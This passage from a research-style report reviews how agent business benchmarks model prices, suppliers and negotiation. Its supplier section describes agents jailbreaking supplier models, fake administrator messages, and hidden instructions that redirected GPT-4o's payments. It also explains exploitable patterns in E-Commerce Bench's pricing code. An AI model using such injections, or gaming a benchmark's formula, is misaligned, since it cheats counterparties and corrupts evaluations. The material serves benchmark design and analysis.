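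The random prices gave an average elasticity of −0.34, while the ordinary prices gave about −2.0. A 10 percent price increase would therefore reduce sales by about 3 percent according to the experiment and about 20 percent according to ordinary price data. Bray and colleagues found the same gap for individual categories and products.

| Source | Elasticity, without the minus sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
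| Bray and colleagues, random prices | 0.34 | Experiment in 82 grocery stores |
| Bray and colleagues, ordinary prices | About 2.0 | Sales records from 34 grocery stores |
| EcoGym | 1 to 3 | Instructions to a language model |
| AutoVend | 2.4 to 3.5 | The designers' choice |
| E-Commerce Bench, excluding the quadratic curve | 1.4 to 4.9 | Set by hand after log analysis |

The assumed figures are much closer to the conventional estimate than to the experimental one. AutoVend's figures are seven to ten times the experimental average. They apply to a product's attraction rather than directly to its sales, but the two effects are nearly the same when the product is one of many, so the comparison is fair.

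The difference in elasticity has a large effect on the best price. If the can has an elasticity of 2 at its reference price, the best price is $2.00 under both the linear and the constant-elasticity form. With an elasticity of 0.34, the best price is $4.44 under the linear form, and the constant-elasticity form has no best price. An agent that keeps its prices near the reference would therefore appear to price well in a simulator with an elasticity of 2 but too low in one with an elasticity of 0.34.

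It would still be a mistake to treat 0.34 as a realistic elasticity for a vending simulator, because it is an average for supermarket products and a person choosing a snack from a machine at work is in a different situation. The long-term response may also be larger, since supermarket shoppers may not notice a temporary increase but may change stores if high prices last. If 0.34 were the full long-term response, the chain could have raised its profit by increasing prices on a typical product, and its managers would probably have noticed. The experiment casts more doubt on the method behind the usual estimates than on any particular vending elasticity.

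The vending company behind AutoVend could directly measure how sales respond to prices by raising all prices by 10 percent in a random half of its machines, then swapping the two halves. AutoVend's equations predict that sales would fall by about 9.5 percent on a typical shelf with an elasticity of 3. A test on 99 machines could detect a fall of that size in about a month, according to a rough calculation from the noise in the company's sales. Measuring the response for each type of site, or for single products, would take longer.

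Without such an experiment, designers can at least check how much their results depend on the elasticities they assume. They could run the same agents with elasticities of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and see whether the ranking changes. This check matters most for measures such as AutoVend's pricing regret, which compares an agent's prices with the best prices under the elasticities that Shi and colleagues chose.

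## Suppliers played by a model and suppliers run by rules

An agent's profit depends on both what it pays for stock and what it charges. For the can in the earlier examples, a 30-cent supplier discount was worth about $1,100 a year. How hard it is to win such a discount depends on how the simulator produces the supplier's answers. With a *model-played supplier*, a language model generates the prices, decisions and messages. With a *rule-based supplier*, fixed code sets the prices and decisions, though a language model may write the messages.

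### An email to a real wholesaler

In the original Vending-Bench, the agent addresses its emails to real wholesalers, but the firms take no part in the test and GPT-4o writes their replies. The program uses Perplexity, an AI search service, to look up facts about the firm, such as its product range, and passes them to GPT-4o along with the agent's request. The reply arrives the next morning, but only if the agent used an email address that exists in the real world.

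An order must state the products, quantities, delivery address and account number. Backlund and Petersson do not list a price among the requirements, and none of the steps they describe sets a *reservation price*, the lowest price a supplier will accept. GPT-4o also decides whether each product counts as small or large, which determines the slots it fits.

The advantage of this method is that the agent can write anything to the supplier without anyone having to program a response in advance. In the email reporting its Red Bull sales, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also told the supplier that it had to change an order because money was short.

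Andon Labs describes how the tougher and less reliable suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 behave, but not how the program produces that behavior. It does not name the model that writes the suppliers' replies or say whether any code enforces a minimum price.

This gap matters because suppliers affect how models rank. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

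### Luck and persuasion

In August 2026, Fan and colleagues, most of them from the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models, raised two objections to suppliers played by a model. The first is that prices vary between runs. The same email might bring a quote of $1.00 a can in one run and $1.20 in another, a difference of $730 over a year for an agent that sells ten cans a day.

In September 2026, Andon Labs' leaderboard listed margins of $373 to $2,094 around the average results of the ten leading models. Those margins also reflect chance in the agents' decisions and in customer demand, so they do not isolate the suppliers' effect. More runs would reduce the effect of luck, but a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens in each run, and Andon Labs averages only five.

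Fan and colleagues' second objection is that an agent can persuade a supplier played by a model to sell below its price floor. If the floor is only a sentence in the supplier's prompt, nothing else in the program enforces it. The test could then become what they call a "jailbreaking contest", in which an agent earns money by finding words that make another model ignore its instructions. More runs do not help, because the same persuasive agents benefit every time.

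The best evidence that a buyer can talk a model into lower prices comes from Project Vend, in which a model ran a real shop. Anthropic reported that customers persuaded the model over Slack to issue numerous discount codes. It let many people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. The episode also doesn't show how often agents persuade the suppliers in Vending-Bench to lower their prices.

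Persuasion is also a normal part of buying. A real sales manager may lower a price for a customer who describes growing sales and promises regular orders. The problem is arguments that would work only on a language model, such as a false message from the system's administrator. Bansal and colleagues found that hidden instructions in a business's description could get GPT-4o to send all its payments to that business, and a supplier played by a similar model might be just as easy to mislead.

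The model that plays the supplier also becomes outdated. If designers keep it so that scores remain comparable, each new generation of agents bargains against a relatively weaker opponent, and profits may rise for that reason alone. If they replace it, they can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) raises a related objection to tests in which one model bargains with another. If an agent buys a can for $1.40, researchers can't tell whether a better negotiator would have paid $1.20, because they don't know what the other model would have accepted. The paper therefore introduces TERMS-Bench, a negotiation test with a rule-based opponent, and reports how 13 models performed in the same 1,800 negotiations. Because the researchers know the opponent's rules, they can calculate a near-optimal strategy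 and measure how far each model falls short of it.

### Code decides and a model writes

Fan and colleagues adapted the TERMS-Bench opponent for the suppliers in E-Commerce Bench. The agent writes an ordinary message and adds a marked block with an offer, acceptance or rejection for a named product. A program reads the block, removes it from the message and sends the rest to a language model.

Fixed code, which Fan and colleagues call the *negotiation kernel*, then decides how to respond to the offer. It first checks whether to accept, then whether to walk away, and otherwise calculates a new quote. The language model then writes the supplier's reply from the decision and the exact price. For a new quote, it is also told whether to use a positive, neutral or negative tone. The model can word a refusal in a friendly way, but it can't change the refusal to an acceptance.

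A final check catches prices that the language model misstates. Suppose the code sets a price of ¥118.92 but the model writes ¥108.92. If the agent accepts ¥108.92, the program refuses the order, because the accepted price must be within ¥0.005 of the code's quote. The agent has wasted a message, which takes 30 minutes of its working day, but it can't buy at the wrong price.

One action, joining the paid membership that some suppliers offer, does not use the marked block. Instead, a separate program checks the agent's ordinary sentences for agreement to join. The section "Fraudulent and unreliable suppliers" explains why joining is a mistake.

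### How the code bargains

Suppose a product has a reference price of ¥200, and its supplier normally opens at ¥150 and will not sell for less than ¥100. The kernel measures price differences against a width R. For an honest supplier, R is 1.5 times the normal opening quote, or ¥225 here.

The kernel never accepts an offer below ¥100, whatever the agent writes. For an offer p at or above the floor f, the probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where:

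z = 6(p − f)/R + u − 2(1 − √(k/10)) + adjustments

Here u is the supplier's urgency, between zero and one, and k is the round number. The adjustments depend on how the agent has changed its earlier offers. If the agent offers ¥105 in the first round and ¥110 in the second, a friendly supplier, with an urgency of 0.65, has a 45 percent chance of accepting the second offer, while a tough supplier has a 17 percent chance.

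A supplier can walk away only in the fifth round or later, and only if the offer is below its floor. In the fifth round, the chance that it walks away is about 4 percent for an offer of ¥90 and 38 percent for an offer of ¥70.

If the supplier neither accepts nor leaves, its new quote is:

new quote = old quote − λ(old quote − f) + random noise

So λ is the share of the remaining distance to the floor that the supplier gives up in one round. The kernel calculates it as:

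λ = 0.12 + 0.28u − mc + s

The term c is the average increase in the agent's last three offers, or in all of them if it has made fewer than three, divided by R. The number m sets how strongly the supplier reacts to those increases. The term s is 0.10 for a conciliatory supplier, −0.10 for an aggressive one and zero otherwise. The code keeps λ between zero and one.

The minus sign before mc makes the supplier firmer when an agent raises its offers quickly. The table shows the next quote after ¥150, without noise, for four of the six honest types when the agent raises its offer by ¥5 or ¥20 and the supplier does not accept.

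| Type of supplier | m | Next quote after a ¥5 increase | Next quote after a ¥20 increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 0.45 | ¥129.70 | ¥131.20 |
| Friendly | 0.50 | ¥135.50 | ¥137.10 |
| Strategic | 1.80 | ¥143.30 | ¥149.30 |
| Tough | 2.60 | ¥144.90 | ¥150.00 |

How quickly the agent raises its offer hardly matters with an enthusiastic or friendly supplier, but a tough one stops lowering its price once the agent's increases average about ¥14. Because the kernel averages up to three increases, one large increase can still hurt the agent two rounds later.

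The rule makes sense because a buyer who quickly raises an offer from ¥90 to ¥110 can probably pay more, so a seller gains by waiting. Fan and colleagues cite research that found that people who concede quickly are at the same disadvantage.

### What still varies between runs

Fan and colleagues call this design deterministic, although it uses random numbers to determine whether the supplier accepts or walks away and to add noise to each quote. The program calculates these numbers from a *seed*, a starting value that depends only on the supplier, the product and how many times the two sides have finished bargaining over it. An agent that makes the same offers in the same order therefore gets the same prices and decisions in every run.

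The language model may still word the same decision differently, and a supplier's catalogue may advertise a different number of delivery days. A change in wording can lead an agent to make a different offer or choose a different supplier, after which the prices differ too. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that wording adds noise to their measure of fraud avoidance, because an agent often has to recognise a fraudulent supplier by what the supplier writes.

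The agents still behave randomly, so scores can vary widely even when the suppliers are repeatable. Over five runs of E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5's final assets had a standard deviation equal to 88 percent of their average. Andon Labs gives a margin of 18 percent for the same model in Vending-Bench 2. Two of the five E-Commerce Bench runs ended in early bankruptcy, and the businesses differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the suppliers. It does show that most of the variation in a score can come from the agent.

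### What the rules leave out

A rule-based supplier can respond only to moves its author foresaw, which is the argument for having a model play the supplier. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent can only offer, accept or reject a price, so it can't trade faster payment for a discount, buy two products as a package or arrange to return unsold stock. The supplier's language model may reply politely to such a proposal, but the price stays the same.

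In one negotiation, GPT-5.6 Sol was reordering 50 units of a health product from a supplier called Ridge Express. It cited the ¥103.11 it had paid last time, then offered ¥110 with immediate payment and a promise of continuing demand. A real wholesaler might have valued all of that, but the kernel used only the offers and the round number to calculate its reply of ¥116.74.

The formula also has no term for quantity, so the unit price is the same for 5,000 units as for 50, and it doesn't reward loyalty. The language model is given a record of earlier deals and can thank the agent for its business, but each purchase starts a new negotiation with the same price floor. An agent that has learned to offer large, regular orders in return for a discount, as real buyers do, gains nothing by doing so here.

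An agent can also learn the pattern in the rules and exploit it. Since no supplier walks away before the fifth round, the agent can repeat an unacceptably low offer without risk and concede nothing, which keeps λ as high as possible. A friendly supplier that opened at ¥150 would come down to about ¥117 by the fourth round, and the agent could then accept. Real suppliers might stop replying to a buyer who sent the same bad offer four times.

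The opening quote reveals even more. In all 60 product categories, Fan and colleagues set the normal opening quote halfway between the floor and the reference price, apart from rounding. An agent that knew this could estimate the floor of an honest supplier:

floor ≈ 2 × opening quote − reference price

For the Ridge Express product, the normal quote of ¥149.81 and the reference price of ¥199.75 give an estimated floor of ¥99.87, compared with a true floor of ¥101.27. Random variation in the quote would typically shift the estimate by about ¥9. The agent also needs to know the reference price to use the shortcut. Fan and colleagues usually describe this price as public, but they mark it as hidden in their account of this negotiation.

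No model's average deal came close to the floor, so the tested models do not appear to have found this shortcut. But the code is public, so a later model could learn the pattern in training. Designers could make that harder by drawing the gap between quote and floor at random for each product, much as TERMS-Bench does with its price limits. An agent could also learn the habits of a supplier played by a model, although nobody can read those habits from a formula. Zhang and colleagues describe their calculated strategy as the best one against their own simulator, not as the best way to negotiate with people.

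A designer could also combine the two methods. A language model could sort an unusual proposal into a category, such as early payment, and fixed code could then calculate the proposal's value without going below the floor. E-Commerce Bench already uses a separate program to interpret the agent's words when the agent joins a membership scheme.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) instead gives the suppliers businesses of their own. In its coffee market, language-model agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers, and they can send each other any message and agree to any trade. A farm that sells its beans too cheaply hurts its own results, which gives the model running it a reason to resist low prices. But the evaluated agent's score then depends on how well the other five firms perform, so it is again hard to separate its skill from theirs.

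The Qwen team also ranks its own models on E-Commerce Bench. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview came fifth of 18 and first among the ten models with downloadable weights. The team chose the supplier rules and the scoring measures, so it could have favoured its own models, even unintentionally. The rest of the ranking gives little sign of that, since two older Qwen models finished in the last two places. Other researchers can also run the public code.

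### Suppliers that do not bargain

The dispute does not arise in MerchantBench and RetailBench because their suppliers do not negotiate. In MerchantBench, the simulator decides at random every hour whether a product's supplier will change its price, withdraw the product or take longer to ship. Shi and colleagues based the probabilities on records of how real suppliers on the platform filled their orders. Each disruption lasts a random time, after which the supplier returns to its normal terms. A supplier can also run out of stock if orders arrive faster than it restocks.

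The agent can see the supplier's new price or delay but not how long it will last. Since the store buys each item only after a customer orders it, a rise in the supplier's price immediately reduces the margin on every sale. If an item sells for ¥20 and its cost rises from ¥12 to ¥18, the margin falls from ¥8 to ¥2. The agent acts only once every 12 hours, so it may fill half a day's orders at the lower margin before it can respond. Removing the product resets its listing's exposure to 20 percent, so if the listing is near its peak and the disruption is short, raising the product's price may be better than removing it.

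RetailBench tests how agents choose between suppliers. Zhang and colleagues give each product five suppliers. One has the best quality, another has the lowest price and the worst quality, and the other three fall in between. News can raise or lower purchase costs, but it affects all five equally, so agents can't avoid a price rise by switching. Agents can't see quality directly, and they mostly bought on price. Across all runs, they chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6 percent of order lines and the highest-quality one for 21.5 percent. Picking at random would give 20 percent for each.

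Zhang and colleagues note that RetailBench leaves out strategic supplier behaviour. Its suppliers do not charge an agent more if it depends on them, or less if it threatens to leave.

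## Negotiating prices with suppliers and buyers

A supplier's first quote is usually higher than the lowest price it will accept, so an agent can often pay less by asking. Researchers measure how well the agent negotiates by comparing the agreed price with the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay.

### The range of possible agreement

A *reservation price* is the worst price a party will accept, meaning the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. If the buyer's limit is above the seller's, any price between them makes both better off. The gap is the *range of possible agreement*, and the buyer's *surplus share* is the part of it that the buyer keeps:

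surplus share = (buyer's limit − price)/(buyer's limit − seller's limit)

In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues treat a product's reference price as its resale value, and therefore as the most the agent can pay without losing money. A health product from Ridge Express has a reference price of ¥199.75. The supplier opens at ¥149.81 and has a hidden floor of ¥101.27, so the bargaining range, from the floor to the reference price, is ¥98.48. An agent that accepts the opening quote gains ¥49.94, or 0.51 of the range. An agent that buys at ¥115 gains ¥84.75, or 0.86 of the range.

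The agent's real limit is somewhat lower than ¥199.75, because it also pays for shipping and the platform's commission. A deal at ¥195 would count as a small gain on this measure but would probably lose money.

An *outside option* is what a party can get if the negotiation fails. Suppose another supplier has already offered the same product at ¥120. The agent should then refuse to pay Ridge Express more than that, so the range shrinks to ¥18.73, and a deal at ¥115 gives the agent only 27 percent of it. The agent can use the rival offer to decide when to stop bargaining. Mentioning the offer to a supplier in E-Commerce Bench won't lower the price, though it might with a real supplier, because the benchmark's pricing formula doesn't include rival offers.

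### How much of the range agents win

In E-Commerce Bench, the 18 models' average share in deals with honest suppliers ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7. A model that accepted every opening quote would score about 0.50, so Kimi K2.6 gained about a tenth of the range by bargaining. For the Ridge Express product, the lowest and highest averages correspond to prices of about ¥141 and ¥120, a difference of about ¥1,060 on an order of 50 units.

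Refusing the first quote may explain part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5 have the three highest scores, and they never accepted a first quote. Kimi K2.6 accepted first quotes most often. The type of supplier mattered much less, since average shares differed by only 0.05 between the six types of honest supplier.

Agents also bought little from the toughest type of supplier, which makes up 11 percent of honest suppliers but received 4.8 percent of the money spent with them. Agents cannot see a supplier's type, so they may have turned to other suppliers when a price did not fall.

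The bargaining score weights every deal equally, whether the agent buys five units or 5,000, so it measures skill in an average negotiation rather than total savings.

### Why a high agreement rate means little

Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal, and in 72 of those the agent rejected the supplier. Agents abandoned another 10.9 percent of the negotiations they opened, which Fan and colleagues count neither as agreements nor as failures. The agreement rate of over 99 percent does not by itself show that the agents negotiated well, because an agent could reach 100 percent by accepting every first quote.

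In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues compared agreement rates with surplus shares more systematically. Each of the 13 models negotiated 1,800 times, half as the buyer and half as the seller. In 1,200 of these negotiations, some price would have benefited both sides. The table gives results from those 1,200 for the models and for a simple program that moves 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

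| Negotiator | Agreement rate | Share when it agreed | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.597 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro almost always reached a deal but conceded nearly half of the range. GLM-5.1 failed to reach a deal in about one in 20 negotiations but did much better overall. The agreement rate distinguishes a very poor negotiator such as GPT-4o-mini from the other models, but it barely differs among the rest.

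The overall share counts a failed negotiation as zero. In a business with several suppliers, this often overstates the loss, because the agent can buy elsewhere. An agent that bargains hard and sometimes walks away may therefore be an even better buyer than the table shows.

Agreement can also be a mistake. In the other 600 negotiations, no price suited both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one.

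Zhang and colleagues also ran 192 purchases with resale values, order sizes and costs, to express the differences in money. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best simple program earned $48,776, although both walked away equally often. Claude still missed 29 percent of the profit it could have made.

### Tough bargaining does not have to lose deals

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a buyer that holds out for a low price loses more deals. Five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each bought from and sold to every model, including themselves, in 15,000 negotiations in total over products listed on Craigslist and Amazon. The seller named the first price, and the two sides had up to ten rounds to agree.

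OpenAI's o3 was the toughest buyer and also closed the most deals. It bought successfully 98.0 percent of the time when a beneficial deal was possible, and kept 47.2 percent of the range. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its offers faster than any other buyer, but it closed only 86.4 percent of possible deals and kept 24.3 percent of the range. It also negotiated for the fewest rounds.

The two goals did conflict when Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models to negotiate. The models first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations with itself. They then practiced against GPT-4.1 through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward.

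| Result against GPT-4.1 | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's share as buyer | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Larger model's deal rate as seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms. As a seller, the larger model held out too much, since a seller that loses half its deals has to double its share of the remaining ones to earn as much as before. Reinforcement learning restored the lost deals but removed the price gains.

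Bergemann and colleagues trace this reversal to the reward, which was based partly on the model's share of the surplus. They set that share to zero both when the model walked away and when it accepted a loss, so walking away earned less than a poor but profitable deal and no more than a loss-making one. When no good deal was possible, the smaller model's rate of loss-making sales to o3-mini fell from 4.0 percent to 0.25 percent after imitation and then rose to 6.5 percent.

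### Reading the other side

In TERMS-Bench, some opponents write messages that hint at how firm they really are, while others reveal little. Such hints could help an agent work out the supplier's limit and bargain more precisely, but all 13 models won a smaller share from the opponents that gave hints, by 0.009 to 0.063. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain erratically.

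The models also had to estimate the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude after each round. Over ten rounds, every leading model's estimates stayed just as inaccurate or got worse. Zhang and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities for these traits that the conversation implied, which closed only 1 percent of the gap between its results and the near-optimal strategy. Telling it the actual limit, urgency and attitude closed the whole gap. A single conversation therefore does not reveal these traits well.

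### Buying the same product again

An agent that buys repeatedly from one supplier has better evidence of that supplier's price floor. An honest supplier's floor in E-Commerce Bench never changes, so it can't be higher than the lowest price the agent has paid. A sensible agent would start its next negotiation at or below that price.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the models did this by comparing the price of each of 8,647 repeat purchases with the lowest price the agent had already paid that supplier for the same product. They then shuffled each set of prices into a random order and calculated how much the agent would have overpaid in that order.

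Suppose an agent pays ¥105, then ¥110, then ¥120. Compared with the lowest price it has already paid, it overpays by ¥5 on the second purchase and ¥15 on the third, an average of ¥10. If a new lowest price counts as no overpayment, the average across all six possible orders of these prices is ¥5.83. The agent's ratio is 10 divided by 5.83, or 1.71. A ratio of one would mean its prices had no particular order, and a ratio below one would mean they tended to fall.

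The shuffling keeps one lucky deal from distorting the result. An agent that once paid an unusually low price will look worse on later purchases, but the shuffled orders include that price too.

Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview (0.834) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.918) scored below one, and the median was 1.369. For 15 models, the overpayment was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average, so the prices they paid tended to rise during the year. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview was the only model whose overpayment was more than two standard deviations below its shuffled average.

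Forgetting is one possible cause. The simulator does not show the agent deals again once they have dropped out of its history, and only 2.1 percent of tool calls used the permanent notes. Another possible cause is that the models receive no training during a run, so they can improve only by reasoning about their own records. Fan and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

Forgetting earlier prices cannot explain every higher offer. When GPT-5.6 Sol reordered from Ridge Express, it cited its previous price and still offered nearly ¥7 more. The agent could also look up what it had paid for any goods still in its warehouse. A busy agent might reasonably accept a higher price to save time, but the published measure does not test this.

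The supplier's opening quote also varies randomly between negotiations, and Fan and colleagues did not record it. This variation could explain some individual price rises, but it should not make prices drift upward for most of the models.

### The cost of waiting and of bad arithmetic

Bargaining for longer can get a better price, but it delays the sale. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs logically after every offer.

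In the 9,840 negotiations, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60 (no currency is stated). The buyer knows whether average demand will be 40 or 80 units, while the seller considers both equally likely. They negotiate an order size and a total payment over at most ten rounds.

In the main experiment, the models agreed 98.9 percent of the time, and their contracts achieved 95.4 percent of the greatest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of later agreements, the models achieved only 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat this reduction as a stress test, because a round between two language models may last only seconds.

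In a business simulation, the cost of delay depends on the agent's stock. Vending-Bench suppliers reply the next day, so another email delays the order by a day. If the agent is ordering 60 cans, an email that lowers the price by 10 cents a can saves $6. This is worthwhile while the machine still has stock, but not if the machine stands empty for an extra day and loses the $10 a day that the can earns in the earlier examples. An agent should therefore start negotiating well before it runs out.

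The weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-level models and zero for the strongest. GPT-4o-mini was one of the weakest models in this experiment, but in TERMS-Bench it never accepted a deal when no beneficial one existed.

The difference may come from the arithmetic each test requires. TERMS-Bench gives an agent its limit as a single number. The buyer in the supply-chain experiment must calculate how many units it can expect to sell to know whether a contract is profitable. A shop agent faces a similar task, because its true limit depends on shipping, returns and unsold stock. A small program that calculates the expected profit before the agent accepts an offer could prevent many of these mistakes.

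### Terms other than price

When two sides negotiate only a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Negotiating other terms as well can make both better off. Suppose faster delivery is worth $6 to a buyer and costs the seller $2. Adding it to the contract creates $4 of value, which the two sides can split by adjusting the price.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents negotiate using AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiations over online purchases, food delivery, taxi rides and flats. The agents see product descriptions and images, and bargain over terms such as delivery time, returns and lease length without knowing how much the other side values each one. The same model normally plays both buyer and seller.

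The two sides again reached agreement easily, with 0.6 to 8.2 percent of negotiations running out of time, depending on the model. But the agreed contracts achieved only 57 to 67 percent of the greatest possible joint benefit. Both sides missed gains that a better contract would have created, whereas in price-only bargaining a poor negotiator gives money to the other side.

Results were also worse with several buyers or sellers. Liu and colleagues score each contract mainly on its total benefit and how evenly the two sides share it. The average score fell from 36.4 out of 100 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in larger markets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.7 points, while the open-weight model InternVL3-38B lost 11.5. Agents in larger markets also have to choose a suitable partner, so the decline does not come from bargaining alone.

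E-Commerce Bench cannot measure this skill, because its suppliers bargain only over price.

### Discounts, refunds and special orders

An agent that sells has the most to gain from a high opening price when customers can haggle. In a tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, compared with about twice for the other models, and then lowered its price quickly. o3 kept 77.0 percent of the bargaining range as a seller and still closed 95.6 percent of possible deals, more than any other model.

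This approach lets a seller charge customers different prices according to how strongly they resist. It would not work on most simulated customers, because they only accept or refuse a posted price. If the agent sets an extreme price, it loses sales.

A general discount also goes to customers who would have paid the full price. If a can costs $1.95 and sells for $3.00, a 25 percent discount reduces the margin from $1.05 to 30 cents. The agent then has to sell three and a half times as many cans to make the same profit. The discount codes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave out in Project Vend had this problem.

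A full refund on the same can is even more expensive, costing the agent as much as it earns from selling nearly three others. A real shopkeeper weighs that cost against the chance that the complaint is true and the future purchases the customer might make. If a simulator's customers do not remember how the shop treated them, the most profitable policy is to refuse every refund, even when the complaint is fair.

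A buyer can also hide a refund demand in a contract. In a small test by Liu and colleagues, a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added extreme terms, such as a right to refunds for a century. The sellers, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, consistently refused. This is encouraging, but a dishonest buyer would probably ask for something less obvious.

A seller weakens its bargaining position if it spends money on a special order before agreeing the price. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one customer. This raises the product's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else wants the adapted version. Once the seller has spent the money, the customer can offer very little, which economists call *hold-up*.

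Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played this game with instructions to maximize profit. When the buyer could set the price afterwards, no model seller adapted the product, whereas 41.5 percent of sellers did in a similar experiment with people. Not adapting it made sense, because the buyer models offered at most $1,000 when Yao and colleagues told them that a seller had already adapted the product.

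A contract helped only if the buyer could not renegotiate. Every seller adapted the product when the buyer had to either purchase at $15,000 or get nothing. No seller adapted it when the buyer could decline that price and make a new offer, whereas 67.2 percent of people did under the same kind of contract.

An office shop takes the same risk when it orders a tungsten cube for one employee. It should take payment first, or at least choose items that other customers might buy. In the experiment, the models in each game would not meet again, so a regular customer with a reputation to protect might behave better. The drop-shipping store in MerchantBench avoids this risk.

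### Stronger models against weaker ones

A stronger negotiator usually wins more from a weaker opponent. As a seller, o3 kept 67.7 percent of the range against another copy of itself and 88.4 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a buyer, o3 also got some opponents to sell at a loss. When no beneficial deal existed, GPT-4.1 agreed to a loss-making sale 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent, while o3 never did so against itself.

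People may see similar effects when agents trade for them. Liang and Xu describe Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which Claude agents negotiated sales of employees' real belongings without human involvement. The more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. Someone with a weaker agent could therefore lose money on many small purchases without noticing.

General ability does not always predict who gets the better deal. In Liang and Xu's experiments, which company made the model also mattered. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the joint profit was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models tested, kept only 27 percent when it sold to the other companies' best models.

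Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with every extra round. Changing those numbers accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how the agents divided the profit. Restricting the agents to numerical offers, without written messages, raised the buyer's share from 41.9 to 51.3 percent for GPT-5-mini.

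Because of these differences, switching a business simulation's suppliers from an OpenAI model to a Qwen model, or telling them to be more patient, could change every agent's profit even if the agents stay the same.

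## Fraudulent and unreliable suppliers

A low price is worth little if the goods arrive late, break or never come. When a purchase goes wrong, the agent has to work out why. A supplier that bargains hard may still be the cheapest, and one with a temporary problem may be worth waiting for, but a fraudulent one will probably cheat again.

### Four reasons for a bad purchase

| Supplier | What the agent sees | When | Sensible response |
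|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargainer | A high quote that falls slowly | During the negotiation | Get other quotes, and buy if this one is still the best |
| Unlucky | A late delivery, a sudden price rise or a closure | After the agent has come to rely on the supplier | Use a backup, and return if the problem ends |
| Low-quality | A low price, followed by returns and bad reviews | Days or weeks after the first sales | Work out the cost per item that customers keep |
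| Fraudulent | A promise that the supplier breaks to its own advantage | Before payment in some scams, after delivery in others | Start with a small order, check it, and stop buying if it is wrong |

One piece of evidence can have several explanations. For example, a delivery may be late because of a storm or because the supplier lied about its stock. But honest mistakes should sometimes benefit the buyer, so a supplier whose mistakes always benefit itself deserves suspicion.

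Andon Labs included hard bargaining, bad luck and dishonesty in Vending-Bench 2. An unreasonable quote is the easiest problem to handle, because the agent can spot it before paying anything. If a wholesaler asks $2.80 for a can that sells for $3.00, the agent needs a better quote whether the wholesaler is greedy or dishonest.

A bait-and-switch is harder to handle because the agent has already made plans based on the first price. Suppose a supplier offers cans at $1.00, waits until the agent's machine is nearly empty and then asks for $1.60. The agent should ignore the first price and compare $1.60 with what other suppliers charge. If the can sells for $2.00, a small order at $1.60 may still be better than leaving the machine empty until another supplier delivers.

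Spare stock protects against delays. If a machine sells ten cans a day at a profit of $1 each, running out for five days loses $50 in profit. Fifty spare cans also cost $50 if the wholesale price is $1, but the agent gets that money back when it sells them. If a supplier closes, the agent also needs a second supplier. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lists only bank balances, so it does not show how much each agent lost to cheating, delays or closures.

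E-Commerce Bench closes each supplier after it has filled between 10 and 20 orders, a limit that Fan and colleagues hide from the agent. Suppliers closed this way 192 times in 90 runs. An agent that places all its orders with its best supplier therefore drives that supplier out of business, whereas a real wholesaler is more likely to fail from too few orders.

### Temporary problems and poor quality

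Supplier problems in MerchantBench are always temporary and due to chance, and the agent can see them as soon as it checks. Evidence of a bad product takes longer to appear, because refunds and bad reviews come only after customers receive their orders.

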